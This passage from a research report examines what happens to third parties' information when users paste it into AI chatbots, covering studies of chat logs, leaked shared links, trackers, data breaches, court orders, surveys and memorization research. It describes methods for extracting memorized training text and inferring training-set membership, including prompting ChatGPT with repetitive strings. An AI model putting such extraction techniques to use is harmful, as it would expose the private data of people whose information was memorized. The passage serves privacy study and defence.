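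In the examples the researchers published, with names changed, one user reports the figure a business contact agreed to in a negotiation, another complains about a video a girlfriend posted, and a third mentions that their parents are divorcing. Another example is a recommendation letter in a professor's voice that gives a student's mark. Students sometimes draft their own letters, so even a careful reader cannot tell whether the mark belongs to the user or to a third party.

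Mireshghallah's group also found that users who wanted help writing messages often pasted in private texts and emails word for word, especially about work and money. Ruth did this with Owen's messages. The researchers had GPT-4 label conversations that contained quoted emails and messages, but fewer than 70% of the labels they checked were right, so they dropped the category and the study has no figure for it. The labels they kept were 87% accurate on average. By those labels, 3.3% of the conversations dealt with personal relationships and 4.1% with health care.

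WildChat's users may not be typical. The service required no account, which could attract people who wanted to hide what they were doing, and 6.3% of the sampled conversations were sexual or erotic. Mireshghallah's group notes that it would be very hard to tell whether the names in such stories belong to real people the user knows. If they do, strangers can download sexual stories about people who, unlike the users, never agreed to publication and may never have heard of WildChat.

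Assistants let users share a conversation by creating a web page that anyone with the link can open. In August 2025 a second group of researchers, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gathered such links from search engines and web archives, so they did not need to ask users for their chats. Their paper, *Chatbot Confessions*, analyses 100,342 conversations, 87% from ChatGPT and the rest from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They kept only what users had typed, masked recognisable items such as email addresses, and used a language model on their own computer to look for other private details. The model flagged 8.1% of the conversations, most often for addresses and other locations. It rated about three-quarters of the problems it found as low risk and 2.6% as critical, a level that includes identifiable health records and information about children.

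The gap between 70% and 8% is weak evidence that people have become more careful, because the second study ignored public figures and fictional characters, and its users had chosen which chats to share. The researchers call 8% a lower bound because people are likely to reveal more in chats they don't intend to share, and because the analysis left out uploaded files. While checking results by hand, they found users who had uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions.

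To test the model, three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations, and the model agreed with their majority verdict in 77.5% of cases. It missed 31 of the 100 conversations that the experts thought revealed something private and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. These error rates cannot be used to correct the 8%, because a model that raised false alarms at that rate throughout would have flagged at least 14% of the collection. The 200 conversations must therefore have been harder to judge than the rest. The model was worst at spotting job titles and employers, details that could identify Owen to his colleagues after Ruth had removed his name.

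In long conversations with a privacy problem, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat. The researchers could not tell whether users relaxed over time or had reached the point where the task needed specifics.

The researchers' method distinguishes private individuals from public figures but does not record whether a private individual is the user. The study's summary refers to "user identifiers", but the researchers note that the 1,492 names they detected include both users' names and other people's. They do not give a count for each group.

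The most recent collection comes closest to ordinary use. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, who requested their whole history from OpenAI and donated it for $5. This produced 825,000 exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, dated between December 2022 and January 2026. Participants had written most of their prompts before they heard of the study, so they had little reason to hold back.

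GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found personal data in 22% of the exchanges and 35% of the conversations. When the researchers checked 262 exchanges by hand, 79% of its labels were right. Personal data appeared in more than half of the conversations about drafting emails, partly, the researchers suggest, because users name the people involved. Early in the data, 60% to 70% of participants revealed something personal, and the share later rose above 90%.

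The category "family/friends information", used by Karnam's group, is the closest any of these studies comes to counting third parties. The group reports it in 12.8% of exchanges, almost as often as location, the most common type. That figure is hard to interpret. The five most common types add up to nearly 60%, but only 22% of exchanges contain any personal data, so those exchanges would have to contain between two and three types on average. The percentages may instead be shares of the exchanges that contain personal data, in which case family and friends appear in about 3% of all exchanges, which is still roughly 70 per participant.

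The category is also a poor match for third parties. It leaves out colleagues, clients, patients and tenants, and it might include a harmless remark, such as that someone has two sisters.

Donation has the same gap in consent as WildChat, although Karnam's group keeps the data on secure servers and plans to delete it. If Ruth had taken part, the researchers would have received Owen's forty messages with only her consent. An account holder can also use the right to a copy of their data, and that copy includes whatever they pasted.

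### How common third-party disclosure is

Nobody knows what share of conversations contains information about a third party, because none of these studies measured it. Their figures can overstate or understate that share. A detector that looks for names will count a story about Sherlock Holmes and miss a long account of "my boss" and his drinking. Even a detector that ignores fictional characters does not distinguish information about the boss from information about the user.

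The evidence mostly leaves out workplace use. WildChat's users were on a free public website, and Karnam's participants were individuals donating their own accounts. Mollaeefar and colleagues excluded uploaded files, and the personal-data figures in the other two studies come from what users typed or pasted. None of the figures above would include a case file in an agency's business account or a spreadsheet of aid applicants, so these studies reveal least about the information flows that involve the most vulnerable people.

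It is clear that users routinely disclose information about other people. Conversations about personal relationships are nearly always about someone else, and the published examples include partners, parents and business contacts. A cautious guess is that this happens in at least a few percent of conversations, and the true figure could be several times higher. To measure it, researchers would have to classify each detail as being about the user, another private person, a public figure or nobody real. Language models could now do much of that labelling, but the recommendation letter shows why some cases would stay unresolved.

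### Shared links that search engines found

Owen is worse off if Ruth's conversation leaves the provider's computers. The simplest way this could happen is that Ruth shares it herself. Suppose she sends her brother a link to the chat to get his opinion on her draft reply. She thinks of the link as a message to one person, but it opens a public page that a search engine can find and list for everyone.

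In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that Google was listing conversations they had shared, and after an outcry the platforms began removing them from search results. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that in August more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, turned up in search engines. They included medical and psychological questions.

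Despite that publicity, thousands of Claude conversations appeared on Google in July 2026. The Swedish news report *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026) mentions medical records among them, and International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) lists résumés, software access keys and cryptocurrency wallet details. Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

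Removing a page from search results does not delete copies people have already made. Mollaeefar's group downloaded 102,627 conversations in August 2025, and anyone with similar skills could have done the same. For that reason, the group withheld details of its method, and it plans to destroy its copies. The links it used no longer open, but the researchers warn that once a web archive has saved a page, deleting the page or removing it from search results cannot fully undo the exposure.

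For someone like Owen, a public page is more dangerous than a contractor reading chats in another country, because his employer might search for his name and learn that he has stopped taking his medication. Public pages are also the only common route that a third party could discover alone, by searching for their own name. None of the reports identifies a person who came to harm because someone else's shared chat described them. The reports also leave unclear whether the medical records found on Google belonged to the users or to their relatives or patients.

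### Trackers on the chat page

A conversation can also reach outside companies while the user is still typing. Many websites load trackers, small programs from other firms that report what visitors do so that the site can measure its audience or advertise. A tracker on a news site might record which article someone read, and one on a chatbot's site might record the conversation, since the page contains it.

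In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened a new account on each of 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent. Seventeen chatbots sent some information to at least one outside company, and fifteen of those included the conversation's web address or a code identifying it. The address or code does not reveal the text, but it lets the recipient connect later visits to the same chat. If the address opens without a login, the recipient can also open the conversation.

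Three of the chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what appears on a visitor's screen so the site's owner can watch the visit later. All three companies' privacy policies name some outside recipients, but none mentions Clarity. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies, although Gemini sent data to other Google services.

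On the services that offered private or temporary chats, the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity going from those chats to outside companies. Ruth could have kept Owen's information from trackers by using a private chat, even if she didn't know that trackers existed.

The earlier test was limited to one question per chatbot. In a follow-up released in October 2026, *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) examined 42 platforms, 17 of which specialised in education, health or law. In May 2026, they held several conversations on each platform and switched between those conversations as a real user would. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

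Chatbots automatically summarize what the user asked. Each conversation has its own page, with that summary as the page title, and trackers routinely collect page titles. The trackers' designers had in mind titles such as "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot's page title might be "Helping Owen after he stopped his medication".

Bekos's group repeated individual actions on nine general-purpose platforms to see which actions caused a leak. All nine platforms sent a conversation's title when the user reopened it, and six sent a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. Each time Ruth reopened the chat to reread the advice, the platform could send the title again.

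The studies partly disagree. Jazlan's group found conversation text leaving Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, while Bekos's group recorded only titles from Genspark and ChatOn and no leaked content from SeaArt. The sites may have changed their settings between the studies, or Bekos's group may have missed text that trackers compress before sending, which Jazlan's group unpacked. Some platforms have fixed problems. ChatGPT and Grok, which had leaked titles, removed the trackers responsible before Bekos's group finished its work. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, corrected its settings after the researchers contacted it.

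Both studies focus mainly on the user's identity. On eight of the thirteen general-purpose platforms that leaked content, the same company received the conversation and the user's email address, so it could tell who had asked. Someone discussed in the conversation can be identified without the email address if the text names them. "Owen" alone would mean little to an advertising company, but the title of a caseworker's chat might include a client's full name and diagnosis. The specialised platforms raise the most concern here because people use legal and health chatbots on behalf of relatives and clients. AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and the user's email address to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

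Neither study could show harm to a third party. The researchers typed invented questions into test accounts, so no real person's secrets were involved, and they could see what left the browser but not what the recipients did with it. Bekos and colleagues used free accounts on websites, so their results may not apply to phone apps or to the business accounts that an agency or charity would use. Class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, allege that trackers passed on real users' conversations, but this has not been proven.

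### Storage that outsiders could open

Providers and app makers also leak conversations by failing to secure the computers that store them. In October 2026 the research outlet Cybernews found that 302.ai, an aggregator that offers access to many companies' AI models, had left a storage folder open on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The folder held 17.6 million files (22.7 terabytes), including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher total.

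The exposed files appear to include information about third parties. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions business documents, which commonly name employees and customers. The Tech Times UK headline mentions support logs about sex dolls. If those came from a shop that used AI for customer service, the people in them may have thought they were writing to the shop and never heard of 302.ai. Anyone who found the folder could have read all this, but the investigation did not confirm that anyone with bad intentions had. Someone may still have copied the files unnoticed, though no report names a third party who was harmed.

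An earlier leak from Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that claims more than 50 million users, exposed even more conversations, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The app's makers had set up the database so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read its contents. An independent researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including requests for help with suicide notes. Users' relatives and partners probably appear in many of those messages, although nobody has published a count.

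The companies in these cases were intermediaries, and a careful user might not know that all of them were involved. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Fireworks AI disclosed a security incident that exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking and document service. A charity that checked Notion's terms before using its assistant on client notes would also have needed to know about Fireworks.

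MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, is the clearest case of outsiders getting in. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that unidentified parties accessed confidential data submitted by users, including users who had opted out of data storage. Atlas Cloud, another company, warned its customers to treat any sensitive information they had sent to MiniMax as exposed. Opting out was the main way a user could have protected a third party, and here it apparently did not work. The article does not say what the intruders took or whether they used it against anyone.

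### Court orders to keep or hand over chats

A court can require a provider to keep conversations that it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those from deleted chats. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. If Ruth had deleted her paste that summer, OpenAI would still have kept a copy.

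In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The sample is far less dangerous than a public link because it went to the publishers' lawyers and experts, who are bound by confidentiality rules and are looking for news articles. But as with human review, removing identifying details protects a chat's user more than the people described in it. No harm to a third party from this sample is publicly known.

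Courts can also obtain chats in disputes about individuals. In *Heppner*, prosecutors could inspect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. The secrets at stake were the defendant's own, but such exchanges may also describe relatives, colleagues and witnesses. If Owen's divorce went to court, his wife's lawyer might ask Ruth for anything she had written about the marriage. That would include her chat, which contains Owen's messages, Ruth's account of them and the assistant's opinion of his state of mind. Owen might first learn of the chat when the other side read from it.

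## What people say is acceptable

Leaks and court orders show what can happen to Owen's messages after Ruth pastes them, but not whether people in his position would object to the pasting itself. Researchers can look for the norms that contextual integrity relies on by describing an information flow to many people and asking whether it seems right to them.

### Surveys about users' own chats

A vignette is a short invented scenario that respondents rate. In the simplest design, researchers change one parameter of the flow and hold the others fixed. Half the respondents might read that a clinic sent a patient's test results to a specialist, and the other half that it sent them to the patient's employer. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference between the average ratings suggests that the recipient caused it. In a factorial survey, researchers change several parameters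 at once, pick each value at random and separate the effects statistically.

Tran and colleagues used the factorial design in their 2025 survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, who each rated 30 vignettes about their own ChatGPT conversations. One vignette might describe an insurance company in the European Union that had received the respondent's conversations about health to personalise advertising, with personal details still included and without anyone telling the respondent. Respondents scored how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them.

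The average vignette scored 38 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. Even with every safeguard (a request for consent in advance, anonymised conversations and no personal details), sharing with an American hospital scored only about 41 for appropriateness. Sharing without the user's knowledge lowered the appropriateness score by about 4 points, leaving personal details in the text lowered it by 2, and skipping anonymisation lowered it by a little over 1. The recipient, purpose, conversation topic and country made no reliable difference, and none changed the score by more than 1.5 points.

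Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedures such as consent than about who receives the data. Their figures suggest, more narrowly, that users care about being told. Respondents whose vignette said they had been told about the collection, but not asked permission, gave almost the same ratings as those whose vignette included a request for consent, and the half-point gap could easily be chance. Not being told at all, which is Owen's situation, did lower the ratings.

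The researchers also caution that the finding about recipients may reflect a dislike of all sharing, so strong that the hospital and the technology company looked equally bad. In the American Foundation for the Blind survey, by contrast, far fewer people preferred an AI reader if the images would go to a technology company.

In the survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents ranked chats as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. By that ranking, Owen's texts were already more sensitive than an ordinary chat with an assistant.

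Every vignette described OpenAI sharing information from the respondent's own ChatGPT conversations. The survey measured what a user like Ruth thinks about OpenAI passing on her conversation. A vignette in which OpenAI asked her permission would count as sharing with consent, even if the conversation consisted mostly of Owen's words. None of the 9,000 judgements was about a user entering someone else's information into ChatGPT.

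When asked how willing they were to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personal answers, respondents averaged 17 out of 100, and the offer of a $200-a-month subscription raised that only to 25. An inbox contains much that other people wrote, so refusing to connect one also protects those people. The survey does not show whether respondents had them in mind.

### In the place of the person described

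In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to imagine being the third party. They recruited 169 US adults and used 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of invented information flows that break accepted norms. In 40 of the scenarios, the sender shares information about someone else. Each participant kept one role throughout, as the sender, the recipient or the subject. Half read that the sender wrote the message, and half read that the sender's AI assistant wrote and sent it automatically.

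In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of partner violence. Participants saw nine versions of the message and accepted or rejected each one. The least revealing mentions only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing gives Emily's name, the park where she jogs, the organisation whose meeting she attended and the fact that she has started therapy. The other seven vary the amount of detail separately from how easily a reader could identify her.

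People who imagined being Emily, the subject of the messages, accepted about as many messages as people who imagined sending them, and names put both groups off equally. Earlier research had led Guo and colleagues to expect subjects to be the most protective. Recipients were the only group that differed, and they minded names less.

This is the most relevant result available for Owen, but it is fragile. It rests on 406 sets of ratings from only about forty subjects, who gave about ten each. The margin of error runs from odds of acceptance about a third lower than a sender's to about half higher, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants who imagined being Emily also didn't face the risk of having to move house, as the real Emily might.

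Using an AI assistant to send the message made no reliable difference to subjects' acceptance of any of the nine versions. Among recipients, it lowered acceptance of versions that named the subject by 13 to 15 percentage points and raised acceptance of detailed but anonymous versions by about as much. With all roles combined, participants objected more strongly to identifying details when an assistant did the sharing.

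Whether a message identified its subject mattered most in every role. The researchers estimate that participants accepted about 72% of messages that did not identify the subject and between 15% and 25% of those that named the subject, with the lower figure for people with a stronger need for privacy. Extra detail also reduced acceptance, but by less, and it made little difference once the subject was named. If Owen felt the same way, Ruth would do more for him by removing his name than by shortening his story.

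People disagreed a great deal about which disclosures were acceptable. Two participants with the same scenario, role and type of sender gave the same answer for 59% of the versions on average, compared with about 50% if they had answered at random. Some of this disagreement may be due to carelessness, since each person made around ninety quick judgements. But it also suggests that for many disclosures between friends there is no single rule that an assistant, or Ruth, could look up.

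Every scenario ends with a person reading a message, and the assistant's only role is to deliver it. Nobody asked participants how they felt about the assistant, or the company that runs it, having the information. The findings are therefore relevant to what an assistant may pass on about Owen, but much less so to Ruth's decision to paste.

### What users think about while typing

When users explain what they type into an assistant, they mostly talk about whether the assistant will do the task. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 users in summer 2023 and asked each to bring at least three real conversations to discuss. The interviewees weighed usefulness and convenience against the risk to their privacy. Almost all took some step to protect it, but most did not know they could opt out of having their data used for training. One brought a conversation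 that contained emails other people had written.

One interviewee called trading privacy for help a "fair game". That describes a trade in which the person who gives up privacy also gets the help. When Ruth pastes Owen's messages, she gets the help, but much of the privacy lost is his.

The same researchers read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension. They picked conversations with many personal details, so the sample cannot show how common any behaviour is. These users varied in how carefully they treated other people's information. One pasted a whole correspondence about poor living conditions, including the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. Another, who wanted help analysing messages from patients, first replaced every name with a placeholder.

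*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do when nobody has mentioned privacy. Ten computer science students thought aloud while working through tasks in an imitation of ChatGPT. The material included customer complaints, emails and a housing contract, and contained names, addresses and social security numbers. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of considering whether any of it needed protection. Of the other two, one left out a few details early on and then stopped doing so, and one barely used the chatbot.

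In the second session, a panel interrupted each message that contained such details and offered to remove, replace or generalise them. Of the nine students who tried to send flagged details, three anonymised all of them, five anonymised some, and one sent them all unchanged. The researchers had deliberately left some sensitive items unflagged, such as bank account numbers. Four students noticed these items or suspected that the panel had missed something but did nothing, and only one looked for other unflagged items. A caseworker who relied on a similar tool might treat whatever it missed as safe to send.

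Nezhad and colleagues sort the students' reasons for sharing or withholding into seven groups, including relevance to the task, sensitivity and convenience. One group concerns whose information it was. One student was more careful with their own contact details than with other people's, and added that this was "not good". Another shared their own details freely because the details were only their own. None of the seven groups covers whether the person described would agree. The students knew that the people in the files were invented, so they may have felt less responsible for them than for a real tenant. The panel always came second, so practice could account for part of the change.

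Larger surveys have mostly asked people about their own data. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 regular users in the United Kingdom and found that 7% had opted out of training. Many believed that opting out or deleting a chat would make the model forget what it had already learned. Someone who believes this might paste in a friend's messages and expect to be able to erase them later.

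Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, in *AI is from the devil*, included people who do not use assistants among their 422 respondents and found that users generally worried less about privacy than non-users did. Most non-users said they lacked the need or opportunity to use assistants, so privacy worries do not explain why they abstain. The difference still matters for third parties, because a user always decides whether to paste in information about someone who may be a non-user. Even if Ruth honestly asks herself whether she would mind, she could underestimate how much Owen would.

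### Prompts that bring other people to mind

People differ in how much they value other people's privacy. *A Psychometric Scale to Measure Individuals' Value of Other People's Privacy (VOPP)* (Hasan, Weil and colleagues, 2023) presents a short questionnaire designed to measure this, developed from 87 candidate statements in three studies with 1,450 participants in total. Its scores matched what people reported about their own behaviour. The questionnaire measures how important someone thinks it is to protect other people's information, regardless of how much those people care about it themselves, so a high scorer could still misjudge what a particular person wants.

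A prompt that draws attention to other people's data may also make users less likely to share it. In *Exploring interdependent privacy*, Franz and Benlian (2022) showed 330 Instagram users from the European Union a screen asking for access to their address book. Half saw the ordinary request. The other half saw a version that listed the phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays that would go to Instagram and required them to tick a box confirming that their contacts had agreed. In the first group, 18.7% chose to share their contacts, compared with 7.9% in the second.

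The share of people who disclosed fell by about 58%. The 62% reduction given in the study's summary is the fall in the odds. The prompt described no consequences, although other researchers have cited the result as evidence that awareness of consequences reduces disclosure. The prompt showed whose data would be shared, and anyone who wanted to continue had to say they had consent, which few could have obtained from everyone in their address book. Some participants may have stopped because they noticed their contacts' interests, and others because they did not want to tick a false statement, but the experiment cannot separate these reasons.

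Franz and Benlian found statistical evidence that the prompt worked through realization, recognition and respect, the three stages that Kamleitner and Mitchell describe. But they measured all three only after participants had decided, so some people may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice.

It is unclear whether a similar prompt would work in an assistant. More than 80% of the participants who saw the ordinary Instagram request refused it, since uploading an address book brought them little. Ruth needs to share at least some of Owen's story to get useful advice, so she would lose more by withholding it. Prompts can also backfire. Hasan and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people to consider the privacy of those in their photos made them more willing to post.

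### The people nobody has asked

No published study appears to have asked people what they thought when someone else pasted their messages or records into an assistant. The closest questions are in *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict people's answers to privacy surveys. Its questionnaire covers chatbots that can read a group chat and asks, for example, whether members would stop sharing sensitive information there. Group members are closer to Owen's position than ordinary users are, because another member's chatbot may read what they write. But the questions are about members who know the chatbot is present.

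Without such a study, survey evidence cannot show whether people generally accept or reject having their information pasted. It does support the narrower claims that users want to know what happens to their own chats, and that people who imagine being discussed care a great deal about being named. Any broader claim requires guessing what third parties think from what users think. If third parties include many non-users, surveys of users will understate their concern. But hypothetical questions can also overstate it, since nearly half of the ChatGPT users who rated their chats so sensitive also reported using the service for health advice.

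The gap is widest for the people with the most at stake. Tran and colleagues and Guo and colleagues recruited through websites that pay people to take part in studies, and neither group chose participants because an agency or charity held a file on them. A person applying for food aid might object strongly to Daniel's upload, or might accept it if it brought help a week sooner. Either answer would be only part of the evidence. The parents in Marta's case might well object to any use of an assistant, but the boy's need for an accurate report would still count.

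The missing study would be hard to run, because researchers would have to find third parties through the users who wrote about them. Ruth, for example, would have to tell Owen what she had done before he could answer, and the users with the most reason to feel guilty would be the least likely to take part. In Nadia's case, contacting her partner could put her in danger. Researchers could more safely ask people to look through messages they had recently sent to friends, or forms they had filled in for a charity, and rate how they would feel if the recipient pasted each one into an assistant. Participants would still have to imagine the pasting, but they would be judging real information and relationships.

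## Whether a model can reproduce what was pasted into it

If the provider trains on Ruth's conversation, Owen's messages may leave a trace that she cannot delete from the model. Several years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were already testing whether a stranger could get text like his out of a model.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

During training, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of a text in turn, and each adjustment makes the correct token more likely. Most of what a model learns this way is general. It can finish "Yours" with "sincerely" because thousands of letters end that way, without having stored any one of them. Memorization is the exception, when a model stores a particular text. Extraction means getting that text back out of the model.

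A passage in a model's training data is usually defined as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the words that came just before it and picking the most likely token at every step. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a paper about programs that generate artificial patient records, quotes this definition from the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The standard test, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), takes 100 tokens of known training text, enters the first 50 and checks whether the model returns the other 50 exactly. In a patient's record, the first part might describe earlier visits and the second might give a diagnosis.

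Researchers also count how many training examples contain the passage. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) calls an extractable passage k-eidetic if it appears in at most k examples, and treats a lower k as more worrying. A case file that a caseworker pasted once appears in one example, whereas a famous speech may appear in thousands.

Extraction tests can overstate or understate what a model has memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that capable models will repeat almost any passage on request, including prose that was never in their training data, so a fair test must also try similar text the model was not trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that memorized text is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it.

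Membership inference tests only whether a particular text was in a model's training data. That alone can be private information. If an agency trained a model on child-protection files, anyone who could show that a boy's file was among them would know that he had one. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports that early methods seemed to work on the huge collections of text used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. But the tests had used dates to separate training texts from the others, so the methods may have been detecting differences between time periods. In stricter tests they did no better than guessing, largely because a model is usually trained on each text only once in pre-training.

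The methods work much better on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller, more specialised collection, often with several passes over the same text. Du and colleagues also warn that combining weak signals from many sentences can reveal a whole document even when no single sentence does. A long case file would give such a method more sentences to combine than one of Owen's messages.

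### Measuring a secret's exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a way to measure memorization before anyone has extracted anything. The tester invents a secret at random, such as a nine-digit number, and adds it to the training data. Such a planted secret is called a canary. After training, the tester lists every number the secret could have been and ranks them by how likely the model considers each one. The measure, called exposure, is:

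exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, log₂ of its rank is zero, and subtracting that leaves an exposure of about 30 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, log₂ of its rank is about 10, which leaves an exposure of about 20 bits. A number that left no trace in the model would be equally likely to have any rank, and its median exposure would be 1 bit.

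The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone without the model would need about half a billion guesses on average to find the number. Someone who can see the model's probabilities can try the most likely numbers first, and will find it in as many guesses as its rank in that order. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio between these two counts, plus one bit that the researchers added to simplify the formula. Because the secret is random, the model cannot infer it from general patterns, so high exposure is evidence of memorization.

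In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data. The true number ranked as the most likely completion, about fifteen times more likely than the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet a user who entered "The random number is" would not have got the secret, because the model's most likely next digit was 0. High exposure means someone who searches can find the secret, even if nobody is likely to come across it by accident.

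In another experiment, researchers added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the collection. The model was far too small to store all of the text, but when the researchers entered the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model supplied the rest.

The result was different for Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting the ends of sentences in emails, which was trained on the personal emails of millions of users. The researchers planted random phrases between 1 and 10,000 times in a billion word sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest phrases, and 10,000 repetitions raised exposure to only 10, far too low for extraction. Of these early tests, this one most resembles a single paste among millions of conversations, though Smart Compose was a much smaller model than those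 behind today's assistants.

### What raises the risk

In 2021 researchers extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2 by prompting it with many different openings. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that some were rare and sensitive. Later work linked the risk to repetition in the training data, model size and prompt length. In 2023 another group made ChatGPT output training text by entering simple, repetitive strings, which showed that the company's safety training had not removed what the model had memorized.

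A model is more likely to reproduce a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each appearance pushes the model's internal numbers towards that passage again. Larger models have more of these numbers in which to store detail. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Meditron, a medical model. On a measure of 30-token matches with clinical guidelines from its training data, the version with 7 billion internal numbers scored about 10% and the one with 70 billion scored about 22%. A longer prompt also makes reproduction more likely, because it singles out one text among many with similar openings.

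These tendencies have large exceptions. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on German hospital records and found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models reproduced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model stored them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger.

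When a text appears in training can matter as much as how often it appears. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in training data. The maximum exposure for such a code is 13.3. Codes that appeared eight times near the end of training had a median exposure of 13.3, compared with 3.7 for codes that appeared eight times near the beginning. When the researchers made the adjustments to the model shrink over the course of training, as developers often do, exposure was higher for the early codes, at 8.8, than for the late ones, at 1.3. Nobody outside a provider knows when in training a conversation would appear or how large the adjustments would be.

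### Text in the prompt and text in the reply

Most extraction research deals with documents that the model was trained to predict from beginning to end. Conversations are often used differently in training. In the common form of fine-tuning that Schwarzschild and colleagues studied, the model is given the user's message but is trained to predict only the assistant's reply. A pasted case file would be part of the user's message, so the model would not be trained to predict it.

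To see whether this matters, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added an invented customer's name and a four-digit code to 64 of the questions, and the correct reply had to include both. One version of the model could see the code in the question, while the other saw "[redacted]" in its place and could produce the code only by memorizing it. They then hid the code from both models and measured exposure.

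The model that had to supply the missing codes reached the maximum by the time each code had appeared 16 times. The model that could see the codes stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the second model copied the new one every time. It had learned to copy, which was enough to get the answer right, and had stored almost nothing about which code belonged to which customer.

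This is reassuring for Owen. If Ruth's conversation entered training in this way, the model could copy his messages from the input, so training would put little pressure on it to store them. But if the assistant's reply suggested that Owen may have bipolar disorder, which none of his messages mention, the model could be more likely to memorize that guess than his own words. In the experiment, models memorized what the input did not determine. The researchers did not test this case, and they caution that facts about a person may behave differently from random codes. They also say that their result is not a general guarantee of privacy.

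Szep and colleagues studied names that appeared only in the input and had nothing to do with the task. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from a Munich hospital's discharge summaries, then prompted them with the 50 tokens before a patient's or other person's name, plus the name's first letter. A small Llama model got the name right 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but only 15 different names came out in each case. A larger Llama model's correct answers fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. Some correct answers were presumably lucky guesses at common names. The study shows that names can leak from text used only as input during fine-tuning, but the effect was small and inconsistent.

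Both findings depend on the provider training in this way. If the provider instead trains the model on whole conversations as ordinary text, the model also has to predict every word of the case file, and the evidence from patient records becomes more relevant.

### Models trained on patient records

The most worrying recent results come from models trained directly on medical records. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues continued pre-training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes included the patients' names but never left a secure system. The ethics board waived the consent requirement, so these patients were also third parties whom nobody asked.

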